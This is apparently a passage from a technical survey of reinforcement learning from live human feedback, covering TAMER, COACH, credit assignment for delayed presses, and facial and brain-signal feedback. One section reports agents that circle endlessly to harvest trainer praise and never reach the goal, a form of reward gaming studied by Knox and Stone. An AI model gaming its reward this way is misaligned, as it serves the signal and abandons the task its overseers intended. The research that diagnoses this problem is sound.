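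Deep TAMER worked well despite this. Each of the nine trainers played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a new player for fifteen. A session lasted about 18,000 steps and produced on the order of 1,000 presses. After seven minutes, the trained players' average score passed the trainers' average. After fifteen minutes, it passed a professional game tester's average. Six of the nine trainers produced a player that beat their own scores.

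Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods, Double DQN and A3C, learned nothing useful in the same fifteen minutes. Even after days of training, earlier agents of this kind had typically scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270.

Two features of Deep TAMER helped it learn from so few presses. Before the trainer arrived, Warnell and colleagues trained part of the network to compress and reconstruct screen images from random play, which left far fewer parameters to learn from feedback. The program also stored every press with the steps it covered and trained on these records every ten steps, so it could learn from one press many times. Replaying a press saves the trainer effort, but it can't show which of the 76 steps the press was about.

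Warnell and colleagues also had people train players with the original TAMER, and those players failed. The researchers attribute this to TAMER's simple linear model, which couldn't handle images. Since the two methods differed in both the model and the update rule, the comparison doesn't show which way of using the credits is better.

Bowling also suits a wide window because only a few seconds pass between lining up a throw and seeing the pins fall. A press about the result therefore usually gives credit to most of the decisions behind it, and acts somewhat like a Monte Carlo return for that throw. If a game's consequences took a minute to appear, a four-second window would miss the relevant decisions.

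### Too narrow is worse than too wide

The Bowling study is also a rare test of the delay distribution. Poole and Lee (2021) report in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* that Deep TAMER did well with a flat distribution extending to 4 seconds and far worse with the gamma distribution that Knox and Stone used as an illustration.

The trainers' timing may explain the result. A trainer who waits for the pins to fall will respond a few seconds after the decisions that aimed the ball. If the delay was 2 to 4 seconds, the gamma curve gave those decisions almost no credit, because only about 1% of its probability lies in that range. Nearly all the credit would have gone to whatever the player was doing while the ball rolled or the pins fell. The flat distribution puts 53% of the credit between 2 and 4 seconds.

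If the trainer's delay is uncertain, it seems better to assume too wide a range than to risk missing the right decision. A window that is too wide dilutes the credit for that decision, so the learner needs more presses. But if the window misses the decision, the credit goes to something else every time, and more presses only reinforce the mistake. The same applies when a person takes over the controls of a machine, since the error usually came some time before the takeover.

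A trainer may also have more than one kind of delay. They might react to a clumsy throw within half a second and to the fallen pins three seconds later. A flat distribution covers both reactions by including all the time between them. A curve with two peaks would describe such a trainer better, but the learner would need data on real presses to place the peaks.

### Simulated observers with a known delay

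In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) replaced the human trainer with a program so that they could set the delay exactly. In their Maze task, an agent moved through an 8 × 8 grid toward a goal. The program sent +1 when a move reduced the distance to the goal and −1 otherwise. It sent 30% of its signals immediately, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late. The learners that allowed for delay wrongly treated all three lags as equally likely.

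The researchers compared four learners. DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, used only the reward for reaching the goal. A second learner added each feedback signal to that reward as soon as the signal arrived. Deep TAMER used only the feedback. DQN-TAMER learned from the reward and the feedback separately and combined the two predictions when choosing a move.

Adding the feedback to the reward improved on plain DQN when there was no delay, but the advantage disappeared when feedback was delayed. Arakawa and colleagues write that feedback can have a "negative" effect on a learner that ignores delay, but in the Maze results such a learner did no worse than one without feedback. DQN-TAMER still learned well from delayed signals, although its delay distribution was wrong.

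This is weaker evidence for modelling the delay than it first appears. Suppose the agent moves at random and half its moves are good. If it credits each signal to the current step, it picks the right step 30% of the time. In half of the remaining 70%, the step it picks happens to deserve the same signal, so 65% of its labels are correct. Spreading each signal evenly over three steps puts a third of the credit on the right step and half the rest on steps that happen to deserve it, for a total of 67%. This assumed distribution is therefore barely better than ignoring the delay, while the true distribution would give 73%.

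The advantage of DQN-TAMER may come mainly from keeping the feedback separate from the reward. A learner that adds them together also treats each late +1 as something to collect in future, and passes its value back to earlier moves. Arakawa and colleagues did not run DQN-TAMER with the correct delay distribution or with no allowance for delay, so their results don't show whether the advantage comes mainly from this separation or from the allowance for delay.

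As the agent improves, the timing of a "good" also matters less. When nine moves in ten are good, a late "good" will usually be assigned to another good move. A late "bad" remains a problem because it will usually be assigned to a good move too.

### When the robot is late as well

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, found another source of delay when they taught a robot called Nexi to move in response to an object the trainer carried. Nexi could turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still, but it took a moment to change its motion after choosing a new action. A trainer who pressed "bad" because Nexi was still rolling forward might therefore punish the turn the program had already chosen.

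The team dealt with this mostly by making the actions longer, so that each choice was visible for long enough to judge. Turns lasted 2.5 seconds and the other actions 1.5 seconds. The team assumed a human lag of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. With that lag, if presses come at random times, about 60% of those during a 1.5-second action and about 76% of those during a 2.5-second turn belong entirely to one step. Nexi also repeated its previous action when two actions had equal predictions, which reduced the number of ambiguous changes.

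Nexi used a later version of TAMER that gives each step a label made from all the presses that might be about it:

$$y_i = \sum_k c_{i,k}\,h_k$$

Here $c_{i,k}$ is the probability that press $k$ was about step $i$. Two quick presses of "good" during one long action add up to a label of about +2, so the trainer can express stronger approval by pressing again.

Knox taught Nexi five behaviours, including approaching the object, keeping a conversational distance from it and turning away from it. The first took 27 minutes of active training, and each of the others took between 5 and 10. Many earlier sessions failed because the robot's data didn't match what Knox saw, most often because the object had moved out of range of the tracking cameras. Nexi then responded to the object's last known position, while Knox judged the robot's behaviour by where the object really was. An audible alarm solved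 the problem. No delay distribution could have solved it, because Knox's presses were responses to a situation that the robot hadn't recorded. Knox was the only trainer, so it isn't known how well people unfamiliar with the system would do.

### Fitting the delay to the person

Knox and Stone, Warnell and colleagues, and Arakawa and colleagues each chose one delay distribution in advance. Poole and Lee describe the best choice of distribution as "largely unexplored". The delay ranges in these experiments are assumptions about trainers, not measurements.

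A short calibration test could measure how quickly each person presses a button after a sudden event. It would miss the time that the person chooses to wait, which could matter more than reaction time in a game like Bowling. Another option is to try several distributions on the same recorded session and keep the one whose model best predicts the trainer's later presses. That would account for longer waits, but a badly blurred model could also predict well if the trainer pressed "good" nearly all the time.

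### Reading faces

Some researchers have tried to detect people's reactions without asking them to press anything. This could provide many more signals, and it removes the time needed to decide on a press and make it. But it also changes what the signal means, because a person who frowns at a robot may not have meant to teach it anything.

Arakawa and colleagues pointed a camera at the trainer of a small robot car in a physical maze. A neural network sorted the trainer's expression into one of eight categories. The car treated a happy face as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. The network got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car still learned to navigate the maze. The experiment was a demonstration and did not include a controlled comparison.

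Errors of this size are tolerable if they are random. When 15% of signals have the wrong sign, a true +1 averages 0.85 − 0.15 = +0.70, so the learner needs about twice as many signals to detect the same difference against other noise. Errors that follow a pattern are worse because more signals won't correct them. For example, somebody who laughs whenever the car hits a wall will reward it for crashing. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also describes work with facial expressions and TAMER, using the game Infinite Mario.

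### Reading brain signals

Electrodes on the scalp can pick up an *error-related potential*, a voltage change that occurs after a person notices a mistake. Poole and Lee put its negative peak at 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and its positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. The table compares these times with the delays that researchers assumed for button presses.

| Signal | Delay after the event | Basis | Source |
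|---|---|---|---|
| Key press, Mountain Car | 0.2–0.6 s | assumed | Knox and Stone |
| Button on a remote, Nexi | 0.2–0.8 s | assumed | Knox and colleagues |
| Button press, Bowling | 0.2–4 s | assumed | Warnell and colleagues |
| Error-related potential | peaks within 0.08–0.5 s | measured | Poole and Lee |

The brain signal comes early and at a fairly predictable time, so in principle it identifies the event much more precisely than a press does. At 20 steps a second, the range from 80 to 500 milliseconds covers about 8 steps, compared with 76 in Deep TAMER's window. However, the clear peaks in published charts usually come from averaging many trials, while a robot has to learn from single trials.

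Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used these signals to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability $p$ that a person had noticed an error, and the arm received a reward of $1-p$ along with rewards for success and penalties for collisions. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% when it had a detailed hand-designed reward and 0% when it had only the rewards for success and penalties for collisions.

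The recordings came from an existing dataset of twelve people watching a different robot, and the researchers replayed them during training. For most of the twelve, the decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that a robot arm can learn from an imperfect decoder, but it doesn't test whether a live observer's brain signals would be credited to the right decisions.

When mistakes are rare, a decoder with accuracy in this range can also raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, for mistakes and correct actions alike, and the arm makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 actions. The decoder will detect 40 of the mistakes and raise 190 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six will be real. That proportion falls further as the arm makes fewer mistakes. Using the decoder's probability instead of a yes-or-no output, as Kim and colleagues do,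 reduces the effect of each false alarm but does not remove it.

Timing is also harder outside the laboratory. The decoder learned from two-second recordings aligned with known events. An arm that drifts gradually toward a bottle produces no such event, and its observer might notice the danger at any point along the way. Even a perfectly timed brain signal would mark when the observer noticed the problem, which could be a second or more after the decision that sent the arm toward the bottle.

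## Letting one signal update a long stretch of decisions

People judge an action partly against what the learner usually does, so the same action can earn praise early in training and criticism later. TAMER assumes instead that a trainer's opinion of each action in each state is fixed. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH to account for these changing judgments, and it uses the feedback to adjust the policy directly. It also lets the trainer choose, by pressing different buttons, whether to reinforce the last second of behaviour or the last several minutes.

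### The same step, praised or punished

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people online to teach a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest safe route. After every step, the participant rated the dog on a slider from −50 to +50, with labels such as scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats.

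The researchers had programmed the dog in advance, so the ratings had no effect on it. Each participant watched three walks. The third was always the alright walk, but the first two were bad for one group, alright for another and good for the rest. The table gives the ratings for the first step of the third walk, which was identical in every group.

| First two walks | Mean rating | Median rating | What the advantage predicts |
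|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | negative |

Participants tended to approve of the step only when the dog had improved. Ratings after bad walks differed significantly from the other two sets, which did not differ significantly from each other.

The advantage explains most of this pattern. A safe step is better than average for a dog that usually tramples the green squares, because its expected return is low, and worse than average for a dog that usually takes the shortest route. But the dog that had been alright all along got the lowest ratings of all, even though it was only doing what it always did, which is an advantage of zero. Those participants may have been annoyed that the dog had ignored two rounds of correction, or they may have been marking the step as wrong. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as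 Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues) found that people tend strongly to use feedback to signal which actions are correct. But a trainer who only marked steps as right or wrong would have criticised the improving dog too. People seem to compare the learner both with its own habits and with the behaviour they want.

MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback *policy-dependent*, and it causes trouble for a model that treats the trainer's opinions as fixed. Suppose a trainer presses "good" ten times for a roundabout route while the learner is still poor, then "bad" ten times for the same route once the learner can do better. A model that weights all twenty presses equally predicts zero, which is wrong for both periods. TAMER learns from presses as they arrive, so it can recover if the trainer keeps correcting it. Deep TAMER also replays old presses, so it keeps learning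 from the outdated praise.

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) found similar inconsistency in live ratings from 50 people across three games. Nearly identical moments often received very different scores at different times. Ji and Chen attribute this to changing standards, although lapses of attention would look much the same. They therefore compare only moments from the same five seconds, when the trainer's standard has had little time to change. Each window contains ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. Models trained on these comparisons produced better agents than models trained on the raw scores when the ratings came from the 15 people who scored best on cognitive tests. With ratings from all 50 people, the comparisons did slightly worse on one game, so changing standards can't be the only problem with the scores.

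How often people give feedback may also depend on the learner's behaviour. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had some people train a Tetris-playing agent programmed to choose worse moves whenever their feedback became less frequent. Among the more successful trainers, those with this agent gave more feedback than those whose agent always chose its best move. The groups had ten and sixteen people, and the difference was marginally significant. The extra feedback didn't produce better agents, perhaps because the agents learned little from bad moves about choosing among good ones.

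*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the task, the user and the learner's current policy as things that feedback depends on. A learner can try to remove the policy's influence on feedback, as in Ji and Chen's work, or make use of it.

### Putting the trainer in the critic's place

An actor-critic method adjusts its policy using the critic's estimate of each decision's advantage. COACH, which stands for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", has no critic. It uses the trainer's feedback $f$ as the estimate:

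$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this update is an ordinary policy gradient. The policy then improves until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change would make it better. The trainer can't see the policy's probabilities, but they can estimate the agent's habits by watching it.

Silence can now be read as an advantage of zero, meaning that the action was about as good as usual. Once the agent has learned a behaviour, the trainer can stop praising it without changing the policy. A trainer who gave exact advantages would have to stop, because no action is better than average under an optimal policy.

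MacGlashan and colleagues first compared COACH with simplified TAMER and Q-learning on a small grid, using a program as the trainer. When the feedback was the exact advantage, COACH did best, and 29% of TAMER's runs failed to improve in 100 episodes. When the program gave a fixed +1 for every correct action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Each method therefore did best with the kind of feedback it assumes. The experiment shows how much a wrong assumption about feedback can hurt learning, but it doesn't show which assumption fits human trainers.

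### Real-time COACH, line by line

The formula above credits one decision for each signal, which isn't enough for a robot that makes thirty decisions a second. Real-time COACH adds a correction for the trainer's delay and several eligibility traces that fade at different speeds. At every step, the program does the following:

1. It chooses an action $a_t$ from the policy and carries it out.
2. It adds up any button presses since the last step to get $f_{t+1}$, and notes which trace the trainer has selected.
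3. It goes back $d$ steps to the decision the trainer could have been reacting to, and adds that decision to every trace:

$$e_\lambda \leftarrow \lambda\, e_\lambda + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d})$$

4. It changes the policy using the selected trace:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f_{t+1}\, e_\lambda$$

These traces fade as in TD(λ), but they record the changes to the policy that would make recent decisions more likely. Pressing "good" applies all of these changes at once, and pressing "bad" applies the opposite changes. The traces continue to record decisions between presses.

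On the TurtleBot, $d$ was 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds, about as fast as a trainer could react. The program uses the trace to account for slower reactions. With $\lambda = 0.95$, about 62% of the weight falls on decisions made between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the press, and the rest on older ones.

A trace fades to half its strength in $n$ steps of 33 milliseconds each, where $\lambda^n = 1/2$. The table compares the robot's two traces, with weights given relative to the newest decision in each trace.

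| λ | Buttons that use it | Time to halve | Weight 1 second further back | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +1 and −1 | 0.45 seconds (14 steps) | 0.21 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.9999 | +4 | 229 seconds (6,931 steps) | almost 1 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

The trainer chose a trace by choosing which button to press. A +1 meant roughly "that was good", and a +4 meant "everything you have been doing was good". The choice of button gave the learner some direct information about which decisions the trainer meant, instead of leaving it to infer them from the timing.

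Each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach, so with the long trace even the first decision of a session would have kept about 70% of its weight at the end. This is close to Monte Carlo learning, which gives every decision in a run the same credit. The published algorithm sets the traces to zero only once, at the start. Unless the team cleared them between stages of training, a +4 would also have reinforced the robot's early mistakes.

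The best direct evidence that a trace helps comes from the simulated grid. When the only feedback was +5 at the goal and −1 for entering a forbidden square, COACH performed poorly without a trace. With $\lambda = 0.9$ it learned a reasonable route, although more slowly than Q-learning.

### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

A co-author used a handheld game controller to teach the robot five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. In the three simple ones, the robot learned to follow the ball, to approach the ball when it was far away but back off when it was near, and to hide by backing away from a near ball and turning away from a far one. The other two combined simpler skills. In one, the robot went back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. In the other, it learned to drive to the cylinder after the trainer had used the ball as a lure.

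COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time spent checking that it worked. TAMER, with credit spread evenly over lags of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, learned only the three simple ones.

A long trace is useful when the trainer lures the robot to a target. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4 when it arrived. The policy scored each action by a weighted sum of the camera input. The cylinder would have been in view for much of the approach, so the trace linked seeing the cylinder with turning toward it, driving forward and stopping. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. Under TAMER's rule, pressing +4 on arrival would have credited little more than the stop.

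MacGlashan and colleagues report these results only qualitatively, without success rates or numbers of attempts. The only trainer knew how both algorithms worked and used techniques that suit COACH, such as giving less praise as the robot improved. The team designed the image features by hand to detect the two objects, which made learning much easier. They also didn't try the lure with the short trace alone, so the argument for the long trace is based more on how the method works than on a comparison.

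### How praise made the robot forget

TAMER often forgot earlier training on the TurtleBot, so the trainer had to repeat feedback after teaching it something new. In the task with both objects, the robot forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and drifted off course.

MacGlashan and colleagues set up a simple case to show why. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid presses that added up to a large signal. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded this with a single press, it drove forward.

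Suppose TAMER predicted feedback of 5 for staying still and 3.5 for driving forward. A press worth +1 for staying still is mild praise, but it lowers that action's prediction because it is well below 5. If the prediction moves halfway toward the press, it falls to 3, and driving forward becomes the better choice.

Under COACH, any positive signal makes the behaviour more likely, however strong the earlier praise was. If a trainer keeps pressing "good" for a behaviour the agent already knows, the behaviour's probability approaches 1 and the agent almost never tries anything else. COACH therefore depends on trainers giving less praise as the agent improves. A trainer who presses +1 to mean "acceptable, but not as good as before" also strengthens the behaviour, whereas TAMER would correctly lower its rating.

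### Deep COACH in Minecraft

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, adapted COACH to learn from raw screen images in Minecraft. Like Warnell and colleagues, they first trained part of the network on screen images. They then froze that part, so the trainer's feedback only had to adjust two small layers.

Deep COACH replaces the continuous trace with a memory of short windows. Each press completes a window of up to ten decisions, which the program stores and learns from repeatedly. Credit from a press can't go to decisions made before the previous press, which makes sense if the trainer has already judged them. Within a window, $\lambda$ is only 0.35, so the last three decisions get 96% of the weight. Deep COACH therefore assigns credit over far fewer steps than the original COACH, and it doesn't test very long traces. Arumugam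 and colleagues acknowledge that a window may include behaviour the trainer didn't mean to judge.

Stored windows come from an earlier version of the policy. Deep COACH corrects for this by multiplying each decision's contribution by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a \mid s)}$$

If the agent took an action with probability 0.4 and would now take it with probability 0.8, the action gets twice the weight. This corrects for the change in the agent's policy but not for the change in the trainer's standard. A "good" that the trainer gave to a poor early action stays in the memory after the agent has learned to do better. Replay therefore brings back some of the outdated feedback that COACH was designed to avoid.

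The last change was a strong bonus for *entropy*, which keeps the probabilities of different actions close together. A few presses could then change the agent's preferred action, so trainers saw their feedback take effect. The original COACH, which lacked this bonus, sometimes kept repeating one action however much feedback trainers gave.

Two of the researchers trained the agents with the game slowed to a fifth of its normal speed. Deep COACH learned each of two tasks in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 signals. The first task was to find a gold block in a room. Both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER did this reliably after a few episodes, while the original COACH often failed.

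In the second task, the agent had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned to do this with occasional lapses. Deep TAMER stopped often and sometimes got stuck turning left and right. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to its overlapping credit windows, since feedback about a left turn could also count toward a nearby right turn. The comparison is small, with five runs per method on the first task and three on the second, and the researchers left training by non-experts for later work.

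The trainers gave less feedback as Deep COACH improved, which is what an advantage-based trainer would do. But they knew what kind of feedback the method was designed for, so this is weak evidence of how other people would behave.

### What a long trace reinforces by accident

If the robot wanders around a rug on its way to the cylinder, a +4 on arrival reinforces the wandering along with the approach. The signal from one successful run doesn't distinguish the two.

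Repetition can separate a choice that matters from one that doesn't, provided that the irrelevant choice varies. Suppose the robot passes the rug on the left or the right with equal probability, and the side makes no difference. With a policy gradient, each reward changes its preference for the left by +0.5 if it went left and −0.5 if it went right, ignoring the step size and the size of the reward. The average change is typically within about 0.13 of zero over 16 rewarded runs, and within about 0.05 over 100. Suppose the robot also chooses with equal probability whether to turn toward the cylinder, and succeeds only if it does. Its preference for turning then changes by +0.5 in every rewarded run. These figures assume that the probabilities stay near 50%. In practice, early luck may make the robot favour one side of the rug, and it then has fewer chances to learn that the other is just as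 good.

As with the Bowling player's spin, repeating the same run exactly doesn't help. The trainer has to start the robot from different places and lead it by different routes, or the robot may keep taking the detour even when the cylinder is straight ahead.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, proved a general version of this result. Under a trace that doesn't fade, the credit for a decision includes all the feedback that comes after it. If the feedback is the advantage, each later piece of feedback has an expected value of zero, because the advantage measures a choice against the policy's average choice:

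$$\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi}(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}) \mid s_t,a_t\big] = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge 1$$

Only the decision's own advantage is left, so on average a long trace does no harm.

A long trace adds noise. Suppose the trainer rates every decision and a typical advantage has magnitude 1. With $\lambda = 0.95$, later feedback adds noise of about 3 to a decision's credit, and it takes about 37 independent repetitions to put the average credit for an advantage of 1 two standard errors from zero. With $\lambda = 0.9999$ and a long enough run, the noise is about 71 and it takes about 20,000 repetitions, which is more than any trainer has time for. This is a good reason to let the trainer use the short trace for routine feedback and save the long one for the rare occasions when a whole stretch of decisions deserves credit.

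The long trace is more useful when trainers don't give advantages. If they reward only the immediate result of each action, a decision's later consequences appear only in later feedback, which the trace applies to the earlier decision. Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, keeps a trace that never fades and gives less weight to feedback later in an episode. They prove that it converges with advantages, immediate rewards, or labels marking each action as right or wrong. The original COACH can settle on a worse policy with rewards or labels because it doesn't discount later feedback. The proofs assume a perfectly consistent trainer.

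The TurtleBot also lacked part of the protection that the theory provides, because MacGlashan and colleagues made it respond faster by raising the preference for each credited action directly instead of using the policy gradient. Suppose the robot happens to pass the rug on the left two times in three. Over 30 rewarded runs, going left gets 20 increases and going right gets 10, so the preference for going left grows even though the side doesn't matter. The policy gradient would raise that preference by 1/3 after each pass on the left and lower it by 2/3 after each pass on the right, so the changes would sum to zero (20 × 1/3 − 10 × 2/3 = 0).

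A trainer can punish a useless habit directly, but undoing a +4 takes several punishments. Suppose the long trace has credited each of the 20 steps in a pointless turn with nearly 4. A well-timed −1 through the short trace removes an average of 0.64 from each step, so the trainer needs to punish about six similar turns.

For many tasks, it may be enough for a signal to update a much shorter stretch of decisions. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) had people type instructions to an agent in a card-collecting game and press "good" or "bad" as it moved. With a 0.2-second correction for reaction time, the presses labelled 63.1% of the agent's actions. Suhr and Artzi then gave each unlabelled action the label of the next labelled one, if that came within eight actions. This raised the share of labelled actions to 82.2%. They checked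 100 instructions by hand and estimated that the error rate stayed at about 7%.

They also added exceptions for errors they had noticed in the data. For example, "bad" feedback on stopping didn't spread to earlier actions, which may have been fine even though the agent stopped in the wrong place. The agent had already learned from 8,790 instructions in games between people, so the actions just before a good one were probably good too. A beginner's actions are less consistent, so the same rule would probably mislabel more of them.

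## Combining a teacher's judgement with reward-driven learning

The simplest way to add a trainer to a standard reinforcement-learning method is to treat each button press as a reward. The method then passes credit for it back to earlier decisions, as with any other reward. This makes sense if the trainer is rating immediate results. But if the trainer's rating already takes a decision's later consequences into account, as TAMER assumes, the method counts those consequences twice.

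### When later praise counts twice

Suppose a robot can reach its charger in one step by a short route or in three steps by a long one. Reaching the charger earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The trainer understands the task perfectly and rates each step by its action value, which is the total points the robot will get from that step on.

| Route | Trainer's ratings | Read as action values (first step) | Read as rewards (sum) |
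|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Long | 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 24 |

A learner that treats the ratings as action values compares 9 with 7 and correctly takes the short route, but one that treats them as rewards adds them up, compares 9 with 24 and takes the long route. It counts the charger's 10 points three times, because all three ratings on the long route include them. Only heavy discounting, with a discount factor below about 0.2, corrects the mistake.

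A different kind of trainer could have produced the same numbers, so the kind of trainer can't be identified from the numbers alone. If the robot is a vacuum cleaner and the ratings measure the dirt it picked up on each step, the long route really is worth 24, and the learner that looks only at the first step chooses wrongly.

Feedback that measures the advantage leads to the right choice whether or not the learner adds up the later ratings. Here the advantages are 0 for the short route and −2, 0 and 0 for the long one, so the long route scores lower in both cases.

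### Early systems that treated feedback as reward

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe Cobot, a program that learned from the other users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chat as characters. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, starting a word game or staying silent. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and it also counted a hug as mild praise and a spanking as mild punishment. It credited each signal to the latest action, and the learning algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier actions.

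Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 signals from 254 users, or about one signal for every 20 actions. It learned the preferences of those users who showed clear ones, even though its average reward fell, which would normally mean that it had failed to learn. Isbell and colleagues explain that users grew bored with behaviour they had once liked, and that satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback. The total feedback, which a standard method tries to maximise, was therefore a poor measure of how well Cobot was doing.

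Thomaz and Breazeal built a Q-learning agent that learned a cooking task in a simulated kitchen. They added the trainer's signal directly to the environment's reward and used a discount factor of 0.75. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) notes that 16 of the agent's 18 trainers gave praise more often than punishment even in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone found the same pattern among 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris and Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more praise than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that couldn't clear ten lines a game.

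Designers had also been making these learners short-sighted, apparently without noticing the trend. With programmed rewards, the discount factor is rarely below 0.9. Six earlier systems that learned from people used values from 0.7 to 0.99. Even the system that used 0.99 was short-sighted, because its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for 13% of its full value. TAMER was the extreme case, with a discount factor of zero.

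### Going in circles to collect praise

If a trainer gives more praise than punishment, a learner that values future reward can earn more by never finishing its task. Suppose a robot in a maze can walk around a loop of four moves, and the trainer praises three of them (+1 each) and punishes one (−1). Each lap earns +2, so without discounting, the robot can collect unlimited reward by circling forever. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so no finite reward for reaching it can match that total. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

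Mild discounting doesn't stop the robot from circling. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.5/0.01 = 50, while a 19-step route to the goal, with the trainer praising every step, is worth only about 17. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loop is worth 5 and the route 8.6, so the robot goes to the goal. If the loop were right beside the goal, finishing would earn only one more +1, and the robot would do better to keep circling at any discount factor above about 0.5.

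Knox and Stone first tested this with models of the feedback from 19 Mountain Car trainers. Each model served as the reward function for a learner that used SARSA(λ), the trace-based method from the original TAMER comparison. After 4,000 episodes, all 19 learners were failing to reach the goal within the 400-step limit when rewards were not discounted, and 18 were failing with a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers watched five of the undiscounted learners, and all five repeated a circuit. Every learner collected more predicted praise without discounting than with a discount factor of zero, even though they did worse at the task.

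But those trainers had been teaching a short-sighted agent, and might have taught a far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which 42 people recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves, and each move lasted about 0.8 seconds. Each person's robot had a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and training stopped once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

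The robots did worse as the discount factor rose. Significantly fewer reached the water five times with a discount factor of 0.9 or 1 than with 0. Within each group, the robots that never reached the water had received the highest ratios of praise to punishment. Some trainers seem to have adapted to this. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one positive circuit.

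A designer could prevent these loops by making all feedback negative, but the robot would then have an incentive to end every episode as soon as possible, even by falling down the stairs.

### Making the task continue after the goal

The goal is unattractive only because the praise stops there. Knox and Stone removed this penalty by sending the robot back to the start whenever it reached the water, without ending the episode. In the loop example, the robot can now earn +1 per step forever by repeatedly walking to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth about 100, compared with 50 for the loop. The change also corrects the choice of route to the charger, because the short route earns 9 per step and the long one earns 8.

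The robot used an algorithm called VI-TAMER, which learns a model $\hat H$ of the trainer's feedback as TAMER does, then treats the predictions as rewards. It repeatedly updates the value of every square:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\hat H(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which the robot knows in advance, is the probability of reaching square $s'$. The program went through all 30 squares about 40 times per move, so the robot could respond to new feedback almost immediately.

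In this version, 107 people trained robots, and the discount factor made no significant difference as long as it was below 1. Of the 23 robots trained with a discount factor of 0.99, 19 reached the water five times within 300 steps. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful far-sighted learning from live human feedback.

When the researchers started these 19 far-sighted robots from ten squares off the best path, 18 of them reached the water from all ten. When the usual path was blocked, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one of the 14 successful robots trained with a discount factor of 0.9 did so, and none of those trained with a smaller factor did. These results suggest that some of the far-sighted robots had learned where the goal was, not just which moves earned praise, although they may simply have visited more of the maze during training.

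This approach works only if the intended route earns the most praise per step. VI-TAMER counts a trainer's silence as zero, so a trainer who stops praising a route once the robot has learned it will gradually make that route less attractive. The longest sessions lasted six minutes, which may have been too short for this to matter.

This approach is also hard to extend to larger tasks, where a program can't keep updating every state. Knox and Stone tested a version that planned only along paths from the robot's current square. The median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that praise raised the values of nearby squares while distant ones stayed at zero, which kept the robot close to where it had been.

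In a further experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water was. VI-TAMER in the continuing task again did best. When episodes ended at the pit or the water, the weaker planner did better than VI-TAMER, probably because it was worse at finding loops. They therefore recommend short-sighted learning for practical use at present and far-sighted learning for research.

### Four ways to use advice alongside a reward

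Many tasks have a programmed reward as well as a trainer. The reward defines success, while the trainer's feedback comes sooner but can be wrong. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) tested eight ways of using both in Mountain Car. The experiments used a feedback model from an earlier training session to help SARSA(λ) learn from the programmed reward for 500 episodes.

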